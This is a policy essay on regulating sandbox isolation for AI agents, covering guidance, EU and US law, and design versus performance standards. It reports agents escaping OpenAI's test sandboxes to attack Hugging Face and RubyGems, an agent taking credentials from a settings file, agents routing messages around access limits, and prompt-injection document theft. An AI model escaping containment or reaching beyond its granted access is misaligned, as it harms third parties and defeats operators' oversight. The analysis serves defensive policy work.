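The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A supporter of hardware isolation could argue that operators should therefore put fewer flaws within an agent's reach, and that a shared kernel exposes a great many. The agencies don't draw this conclusion, and none of the technical controls they list specifies a container, a virtual machine or any other kind of boundary.

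They ask for more after an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that before restarting any agent, a company should rebuild the affected systems from verified copies and confirm that its monitors, network lists, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. This test is sensible, but it probably wouldn't have revealed a problem when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, because the agents then got out through a different flaw.

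The practices also leave out much of what threatens ordinary users. The agencies count an agent's action as a control incident only if nobody instructed it, and they treat a prompt injection as an instruction. Their definition covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face but not the theft of documents from Claude Cowork. A rule for office assistants would need a broader definition.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed. The agencies do ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. But Hugging Face could not have relied on a voluntary practice for protection, and it had no say in how OpenAI configured its sandboxes.

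### European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that the Act's duties depend on whether a system can affect areas such as employment, lending, health care and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could easily qualify as high-risk, while one that fixes a programmer's failing tests probably would not, although it may have much wider access to the computer.

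The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official summary, says only that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. The article doesn't name an isolation technique. Its wording would support a provider who argued that it calls for a virtual machine on a shared server and lighter isolation on a laptop.

Article 15 also differs from a rule on isolation in what it protects. Its fifth paragraph, which the consultancy DATUREX reprints, requires AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. A virtual machine mainly protects everything outside it from the AI system. Both protections are relevant to prompt injection, where an outsider takes control of the agent and uses it to attack its surroundings. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify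 several legal shortcomings and read the provisions as demanding resilience against disruptions of performance. On that reading, an agent that performed its task perfectly while damaging a neighbouring system might not breach the article.

The EU comes closer to asking for isolation in its code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers that follow the code should put sandboxes around their models to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. This gives sandboxing some legal weight, but the code applies to developers securing their own models and doesn't cover how a firm that rents a model should confine the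 agent it builds.

### American law and the White House accord

The United States has no general AI statute. Mayer Brown describes a patchwork of state laws and industry-specific rules. After the summer's incidents, the federal government chose a voluntary agreement, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

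The accord's most relevant promise is that each company will ensure "its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise specifies a result and lets each company choose the method. An internal team and an independent outside evaluator are to check whether the controls work and report to a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets a single testing method nor creates a government-appointed auditor. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same sandbox was good enough, and the accord provides no way to settle the disagreement.

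The signatories have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, so they could eventually adopt a rule on isolation, as the certificate issuers did for keys, though they would have no root stores to enforce it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

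US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Under the act, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability if those agents hacked something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The act was still a bill when the firm described it in November.

| Text | Legal force | Whom it binds or addresses | What it says of isolation |
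|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Advice | Binds nobody; addresses governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Isolate and segment where possible; no type of sandbox named |
| Red team guidance (NVIDIA) | A company's advice | Binds nobody; addresses users of coding agents | Limits on connections and file writes "mandatory"; virtualization recommended |
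| Control overlays (NIST) | No agent draft listed | Nobody yet | Nothing yet for agents |
| Incident practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Voluntary | Companies that train or test highly capable agents | Single-use infrastructure, permitted destinations, monitored gateway |
| AI Act, Article 15 (European Union) | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | "Appropriate" cybersecurity; no isolation technique named |
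| Code of practice (European Commission) | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models | Sandboxes around models |
| White House accord (Business Standard) | Voluntary | Six signatories | Models must not access systems in unintended ways; no technique named |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Dickinson Wright) | Bill | Would cover companies that build or run agents | Liability for hacking by agents |

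The table does not establish what the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or Chinese rules on agents require. Any of these might affect how an operator has to run an agent.

### How advice could become an obligation

These texts give some support to opponents of a mandate. Security specialists in five countries asked for isolation in general terms, and NVIDIA's team, which thinks well of virtual machines, still put three other controls ahead of them. A law requiring only a hypervisor would reverse that order. The texts are weaker evidence against including a hypervisor in a longer list of requirements, because nobody who wrote them argued that it was unnecessary. Advice meant for every industry also tends to avoid naming techniques, whatever its writers think of them.

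Voluntary guidance can gain force without legislation. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. In a lawsuit over an escaped agent, the victim's lawyers could ask why the operator had no list of permitted destinations when three federal agencies had recommended one. It would be harder for them to fault the operator for not using a virtual machine. Pillsbury says NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers and financial regulators demand, so an overlay that named virtualization could matter well beyond the government's own computers.

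Customers can also demand isolation by contract. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that buyers of business software already negotiate security standards and audit rights. A bank could already require a supplier to run its agents in separate virtual machines. Smaller customers have less bargaining power. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These customers have good reason to want stronger isolation, but they may be unable to change the sandbox if it is part of the provider's product.

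Liability of the kind the two senators propose would give operators a financial reason to prevent harm but let them choose how. The invented firm described earlier could spend $1,000 a year on a virtual machine to prevent escapes that would cost it $600 and other people $5,000. If a court made the firm pay for all the harm, it would buy the virtual machine. It would buy it even if it expected to pay for only a little over 8% of other people's losses, because 8% of $5,000 is $400, which is what it now saves by going without.

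That calculation depends on victims finding out whose agent harmed them, which has proved difficult. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in without naming OpenAI, and OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public library of software, to pause new registrations. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI says it is investigating. An operator that doubts anyone will trace an escape back to it will take the threat of a lawsuit less seriously, but a rule that applied before deployment would not depend on tracing the harm afterwards.

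## Three ways to write a requirement for agents

A legislature, large buyer or industry body that wanted to require isolation before deployment could require a virtual machine, or it could specify the harm to prevent and let each operator choose how to prevent it. Scholars of regulation have studied this choice in pollution control, transport and fire safety, and much of what they learned applies to agents.

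### Design standards and performance standards

A design standard tells a firm how to comply, while a performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where academic researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies compared the two. Participants saw them as the ends of a spectrum, since even a performance standard can leave a firm a lot of freedom or very little. For example, a performance standard might require a railway to stop plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, which is a matter of judgment, or to keep them at least three feet away, which an inspector can measure.

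US presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards since the early 1990s, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. The usual reason is that firms will look for the cheapest way to comply and can switch when a better one appears. But law professor Cary Coglianese and his co-authors could not find a systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese calls the superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural".

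Performance standards work best when somebody can measure the result. A regulator can monitor a smokestack's emissions continuously with a meter. Escapes from virtual machines, like fires and nuclear accidents, are so rare that the regulator has to rely on predictions. Those predictions depend on assumptions, which the regulated firm often supplies. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own analysis too favorably but in good faith.

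Coglianese and colleagues suggest that a design standard may be better where the risk is high and an existing technology is known to work well. Virtual machines on shared cloud servers fit that description fairly well, but those on laptops fit it less well. A design standard can also be a "fig leaf", in the workshop's phrase, because nobody may know how much safety the required design provides. A rule requiring virtual machines would have this weakness, since nobody has good figures on how often they fail against a capable agent.

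In a separate presentation, Coglianese sorts rules by whether they target one cause of a problem or the whole problem. Requiring a virtual machine targets one cause, escape. Liability for any harm an agent does targets the whole problem, as does management-based regulation, which makes a firm study its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based regulation for AI. Their reason, given in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for fixed prescriptions. Agents do vary a great deal, but under this approach a careless operator can still write an impressive plan.

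### Three drafts

Three short invented drafts show what the choice would mean for agents:

- **Universal rule:** every agent that executes code must run in a virtual machine.
- **Tiered rule:** an agent must run in a virtual machine if it acts without a person approving each step and either can change a live system or other people's records, or shares its host with other people's data.
- **Performance standard:** the operator must show that an attacker with full control of the agent still could not reach a list of named assets.

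The strictest published proposal, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), goes well beyond all three. It would hold potentially catastrophic AI models behind a hypervisor and hardware designed together, with physical fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant.

Most of the industry's suggestions are closer to the tiered draft. In its March comment to NIST, Anthropic (2026) argued that an agent confined to a scratch folder needs fewer controls than one that can write to production systems. An analyst quoted by Nutanix (2026), which sells infrastructure software, expects companies to add stronger isolation as agents gain autonomy, access to sensitive data or wider permissions. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments to NIST and found that trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that didn't prescribe techniques. Wallsten and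 Lam single out Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, for asking for virtual machines instead of containers. Cognition already runs Devin in virtual machines, so complying with such a rule would cost it little.

The table sets out what each draft would require of four common deployments.

| Deployment | Universal rule | Tiered rule | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in a hosted chat service | A virtual machine, though perhaps one that many customers share | The same, because the host holds other customers' data | Evidence that one customer's code cannot reach another's data or the provider's systems |
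| Coding agent on a laptop | A virtual machine, even if the user approves every command | A virtual machine only if commands run unapproved and the agent can change a live system or other people's records, or the laptop holds other people's data | Evidence that the agent cannot read keys or files outside the project |
| Unattended agent with production credentials | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | Evidence that the agent cannot take named actions, such as deleting backups |
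| Agent that only calls web services | Nothing, because it executes no code | A virtual machine if it can change other people's records unsupervised | Evidence that it cannot change records outside its task |

### What the drafts would do in four deployments

The universal draft might change nothing for the hosted chat service. A server rented from a cloud provider is usually a virtual machine already, so a company could run a thousand customers' containers inside one and comply. Both the universal and tiered drafts would have to require a separate virtual machine for each customer, so that a kernel flaw would expose one customer instead of a thousand. Neither draft would stop data from leaving through a permitted destination or a shared package service.

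Under the performance standard, Anthropic could keep gVisor for claude.ai if it could show that gVisor's isolation holds. Its best evidence would be the years that attackers have spent trying to break gVisor. A sceptical regulator could reply that, as *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out, researchers have documented flaws in gVisor's network code. The two sides would then be arguing about a prediction, the situation the workshop warned about.

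On the laptop, the universal draft would protect the developer's keys, other projects and start-up files, as long as the developer didn't share them with the virtual machine. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* gives a reason for this protection, citing a 2026 flaw that allowed escapes from an operating-system sandbox on several platforms. The project's files would remain exposed, as would anything the agent could upload. The tiered draft would exempt a developer who approves each command. One person with a laptop can't be expected to prove compliance with the performance standard, so that duty would have to fall on the company that makes the agent.

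An unattended agent with production credentials would need a virtual machine under either the universal or the tiered draft. This would stop an attacker who took over the agent from moving to other jobs on the same host and collecting their credentials. It would not limit what the attacker could do with the agent's own credentials, which is the larger danger. The performance standard could cover that, but its list has to name specific actions, because an agent barred from reaching the live system couldn't do its job. An agent that releases new versions of a website might be able to publish a version but not to delete the backups, and the operator could show this by giving it a credential that doesn't permit deletion. A hijacked agent could still publish a harmful version, so the company would need a way to restore the old one quickly.

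Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing programs, argues that "sandbox" means little for an agent that only calls web services, because existing security policies can protect those services. The argument suits its own product but seems right. An agent that only issues refunds through a web service runs no commands to isolate. The universal draft would not cover it, while the tiered draft would put it in a virtual machine from which it could issue the same refunds. Adding "and executes code" to the tiered draft would remove that pointless expense, but it would also exempt the agent from the rule. Only the performance standard addresses the real risk, by requiring evidence that the agent can't refund more than a set amount or access a stranger's account.

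Some of these agents call a web service that runs code for them. The company running the service is in the same position as the chat provider, and a rule should require that company to isolate the code.

### Losses that fall on strangers

The main argument for a legal requirement is that when an operator skips isolation, other people bear part of the risk. The objection is that a legislature could instead make operators pay for the harm or insure against it, and let them choose their own controls.

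Even when victims can trace an escape, liability is a weak deterrent for operators who can't pay the damages. Suppose a firm has $50,000 in assets, and its agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an escape that would cost strangers $5 million. The expected harm is $5,000 a year. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $50 a year, and it won't spend $1,000 on a virtual machine to avoid that. A large cloud company could pay the whole $5 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it much more.

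Compulsory insurance would close this gap if insurers checked how customers isolated their agents and set premiums accordingly, but insurers may not want to cover agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) refers to a wave of insurance exclusions, though The Box Commons builds credentials for agents and has an interest in the subject. Wallsten and Lam expect that insurers would copy any standard NIST published into their own criteria. Insurance would then help enforce the standard, but someone would still have to write a good one.

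### What buyers cannot see

Buyers of agent products usually can't tell how well a product isolates its agents. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, from NOFire, whose agents investigate failures in customers' live systems, complains that vendors use the word "sandbox" for containers, browser tabs and even settings files. If a strong sandbox costs $3 a month to run and a weak one costs $2, and both sellers advertise security, customers will tend to pick the cheaper one. The seller of the strong sandbox then has a reason to weaken it, which a mandatory minimum would prevent.

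A mandatory label would be a milder remedy. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* suggests asking a vendor whether enforcement takes place in the agent's own kernel or outside it. A law could require vendors to publish the answer. This would help a bank choose a supplier, but it would not help someone whose records an escaped agent copied, because that person never chose the product.

A minimum that names a technique can go out of date. Anthropic warned NIST against locking in particular designs before anyone knows which will work best. *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a similar warning about rigid AI frameworks. Anthropic sells products with several kinds of isolation and would have to change some of them under a universal rule, but the concern is reasonable. Airlock's designers already assume that the hypervisor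 and the host may be hostile, and they use a newer processor feature to protect virtual machines from both.

The standard reply is an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it shows that the method works as well as the required one. This would protect someone who invents a better sandbox, but it wouldn't help if the required technique became weak, because operators could legally keep using it. A rule therefore also needs a review date and a body that can amend it quickly, as the CA/Browser Forum can amend its requirements by ballot.

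### Convenience, and what it costs small developers

Competition can push good developers towards weak isolation. If one company's agent starts at once and can use every file, while a rival's needs a virtual machine that sometimes fails to start, many users will choose the first. A rule that binds both companies removes the rival's disadvantage. Anthropic told NIST that market incentives were "broadly aligned" with security because large companies demand guarantees before they buy, but conceded in the same comment that the market for tools that connect to agents rewards "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both can be true because a bank can insist on isolation, while a hobbyist usually won't.

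A rule would cost small developers the most per customer. If building the isolation costs $50,000, a firm with 100 customers has to recover $500 from each, while a firm with 100,000 customers has to recover 50 cents. According to Wallsten and Lam, ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only group in the NIST docket to raise this problem directly. It warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut small developers out. Cognition (2026), which benefits when firms buy its product instead of building their own, calls virtual machine isolation for agents "a significant infrastructure project".

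*The Sandboxing Manifesto* argues that cost is no longer a valid objection because microVMs start in milliseconds and "pack a million to a server". On a server with 1 TB of memory, a million microVMs would have about 1 MB each, less than Firecracker alone uses per microVM. The argument is about running costs, but small developers worry more about the engineering.

Free software is a better reply. OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026) announces a new version of a free program that gives each container its own lightweight virtual machine. The source is a press release, but anyone can download the program. People whose computers can't run a virtual machine could rent one, and Help Net Security reports that Docker now offers the same microVM isolation in its cloud as on a laptop. These options reduce the engineering work, though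 somebody still has to configure and update the setup. A rule could also spare volunteers by applying to whoever runs an agent for customers, not to someone who only publishes its source code.

A performance standard could be harder on small firms than a design standard. Coglianese and colleagues observe that some firms would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work out how to meet a target. A two-person company could install an approved microVM in an afternoon but couldn't easily commission a study to prove that its own sandbox was equally good. Trade associations that ask for flexible rules on behalf of all their members may therefore be asking for what suits the largest ones best. A rule could serve both small and large firms by specifying one simple set-up that counts as compliance and letting any firm that can afford it prove that an alternative is equally good.

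Wallsten and Lam worry that whichever design a standards body picks will give its inventor a lasting advantage, even if the standard is voluntary. A rule that accepted any suitable hypervisor would carry less of this risk than one that specified a particular product's features. Wallsten and Lam are less worried about a few large companies writing the rules in their own favour, which they think is unlikely to happen soon because too many kinds of firm are involved.

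### Controls a mandate might crowd out

An operator who has bought a virtual machine may feel falsely secure, as the OpenAI case suggested. Even an operator who understands this risk could run out of time for other protections. A small firm might have ten days to spend on security. Restricting its agent's credentials would take four days, controlling its outbound connections five, and building a virtual machine seven. Without a legal requirement, the firm could do the first two in nine days. If the law made it build the virtual machine first, it would have three days left, too few for either of the others.

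A ready-made microVM that took one day to install would let the firm do all three in exactly ten days. A regulator could therefore wait until such products were common or start with the operators who already have them. It could also require all three controls together. Even *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, which makes about the strongest published case for a hardware boundary, also recommends starting each agent with no access and discarding its virtual machine after one task.

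Coglianese describes a rule that failed because regulators had a single goal. US regulators tested medicine containers only for whether children could open them. Adults struggled with the containers too, and some left them open, which put children at greater risk. The regulators eventually tested containers on adults as well. Users might similarly work around an inconvenient virtual machine by sharing their whole home folder with it, so a test for agents could also check that an agent can still do ordinary work under the default settings.

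### When an agent's access changes during use

A tiered rule needs a threshold that operators can recognise, but an agent can cross it in the middle of a job. Suppose a developer starts a coding agent at nine o'clock, gives it access to one project folder and approves each command. At eleven she logs in to her company's live servers from the same account, which leaves a key where the agent can read it. At two she turns off the approval prompts. Under the tiered draft, the agent doesn't need a virtual machine until two o'clock, when it needs one immediately, though nobody has installed anything new.

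Fire regulators have a similar problem. Coglianese and colleagues mention that a building's use may change after officials approve its fire protection for the original use. Agents change faster than buildings. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* points out that developers can review most programs before deployment, but an agent may write new code and install packages during a session.

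A tiered rule could classify an agent by the most access it could ever receive. This is simple and cautious, but almost any coding agent could receive a key to a live server, so the rule would become universal. The rule could instead classify an agent by the access it has at each moment. That is fairer, but the operator would have to monitor access constantly and move the agent into a virtual machine partway through its work, by which time it might already have planted a command on the host.

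It would be better to apply the rule when someone grants the access. The company's servers could refuse to issue a key unless the request came from inside an approved virtual machine, as a model provider could do with its logins. The developer would find this out at eleven and have to restart the agent in a virtual machine before going on. Ghosh's system already treats network access somewhat like this. When an agent tries to contact a destination that isn't on its list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and nothing inside the virtual machine can give that approval.

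*The Sandboxing Manifesto* makes a good case for starting an agent with no access. The agent stops when it lacks a permission, and its request leaves a record. When an operator instead starts with wide access and restricts it, nobody notices an exception that goes too far. But the requests help only if people read them. Ghosh allows up to 30 new ones a minute, far more than anyone could consider properly, so a rule should reserve human review for a few important kinds of access.

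The drafter also has to define access. Octopus Deploy describes an agent on a user's machine that searched a system settings file for the credentials it needed to upload something. Nobody had given it those credentials, so the threshold should count everything an agent can read. Even that definition would miss some cases. In one example from Anthropic, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to see.

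An operator could also stay below the threshold by dividing the work between agents. One agent might read customers' records while another holds the key to the live system, and the two could exchange messages. Anthropic says the industry has not settled what permissions an agent should inherit when another agent gives it a task. Until it does, a rule should apply the threshold to the combined access of all agents that can instruct one another.

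The human-approval condition is the weakest part of the tiered draft. An operator could avoid the rule by showing prompts that nobody reads, and the evidence from Claude Code suggests that many people would approve almost anything. A threshold based on access alone would be harder to avoid. It would cover more agents, including some that people supervise carefully, but those people would lose little by using a virtual machine.

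### How to check compliance

The simplest check is a configuration audit. An inspector reads the settings and confirms that the agent runs in its own virtual machine, with no forbidden folder attached. The audit is cheap, and Coglianese and colleagues report that inspectors find it easier to use a checklist than to judge performance. But it only shows how the agent was configured on the day of the inspection.

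Signed records can extend an audit over time. In Ghosh's system, a separate program approves and signs each connection, each use of a credential and each file the agent changes in the project. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, which anyone can later check for alterations. Ghosh notes that an intact record doesn't show that the job was harmless. His design also trusts the operator, which is reasonable for a firm that wants to control its own agents but awkward for a regulator that wants to check the firm. A dishonest operator could run its risky jobs outside the system and hand over only the records of the others.

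Attestation lets a verifier check a virtual machine remotely without relying on the operator's word. When the machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial state, including its kernel. The verifier, which might be a regulator or a company about to issue a key, sends a fresh random number, and the firmware returns a signed statement containing the hash and that number. Including the number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. If the hash matches one the verifier has approved, the machine started with the approved software on genuine hardware.

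Someone has to decide which hashes to approve, and every update produces a new hash. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* proposes that developers build their software so that anyone can rebuild it from a published specification and get the same hash. A reviewer could then study the specification and know that it describes what is running. This would help a lot, but reviewers would still have to keep up with security updates. Otherwise, attestation would bring back the delays of the C2 scheme.

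The statement also describes only what the firmware measured, so attaching a folder later doesn't change the initial hash. Abdollahi and colleagues write that attestation can't prove that an agent is honest or that approved software remains uncompromised. Their system, Airlock, runs the agent in one virtual machine and its network, file and credential controls in another, so an agent that takes over its own machine still can't change the controls. Airlock also lets a verifier confirm that the two machines belong together.

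Airlock reduced network throughput by 51% to 70%, while the increase in short-message delays and the loss in file performance were each under 15%. The researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks. They tested Airlock on a development board that approximates the Arm hardware it needs, and versions for Intel and AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation. Four of the eight researchers work for Microsoft's cloud business. *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers that promotes the underlying technology. Microsoft and the consortium's members could sell more if a rule required attestation. For now, requiring attestation would be realistic for large cloud services but premature for most laptops.

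Testing is the only one of these checks that measures results directly, but operators can cheat. Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for seven years, and an operator could likewise set up an unusually secure environment for an inspector. Tests should therefore be unannounced and use the settings customers get. They should also use more than one attacker, because a sandbox tested only against last year's model could fail against this year's. Air bag testing had a similar problem. American regulators first used dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

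Rare escapes are hard to measure, even with a good test. If an attacking agent fails in all of 100 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 3% per attempt. Showing that the chance is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* cites a test by Edera, a vendor, in which agents broke into Docker in roughly half of 18 scenarios, while Edera's hypervisor blocked all but one. But 18 scenarios chosen by a seller can't show how often the hypervisor would fail in use.

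Connections and credentials are much easier to test, because a few attempts usually show whether a filter blocks a forbidden address or whether a credential can delete the backups. A regulator could therefore use a design standard for the virtual machine, where results are hard to measure, and a performance standard for what the agent can contact and change. American rules for passenger trains already combine the two. They require carriages to have sections that absorb the force of a crash, and set how much those sections must absorb in a test.
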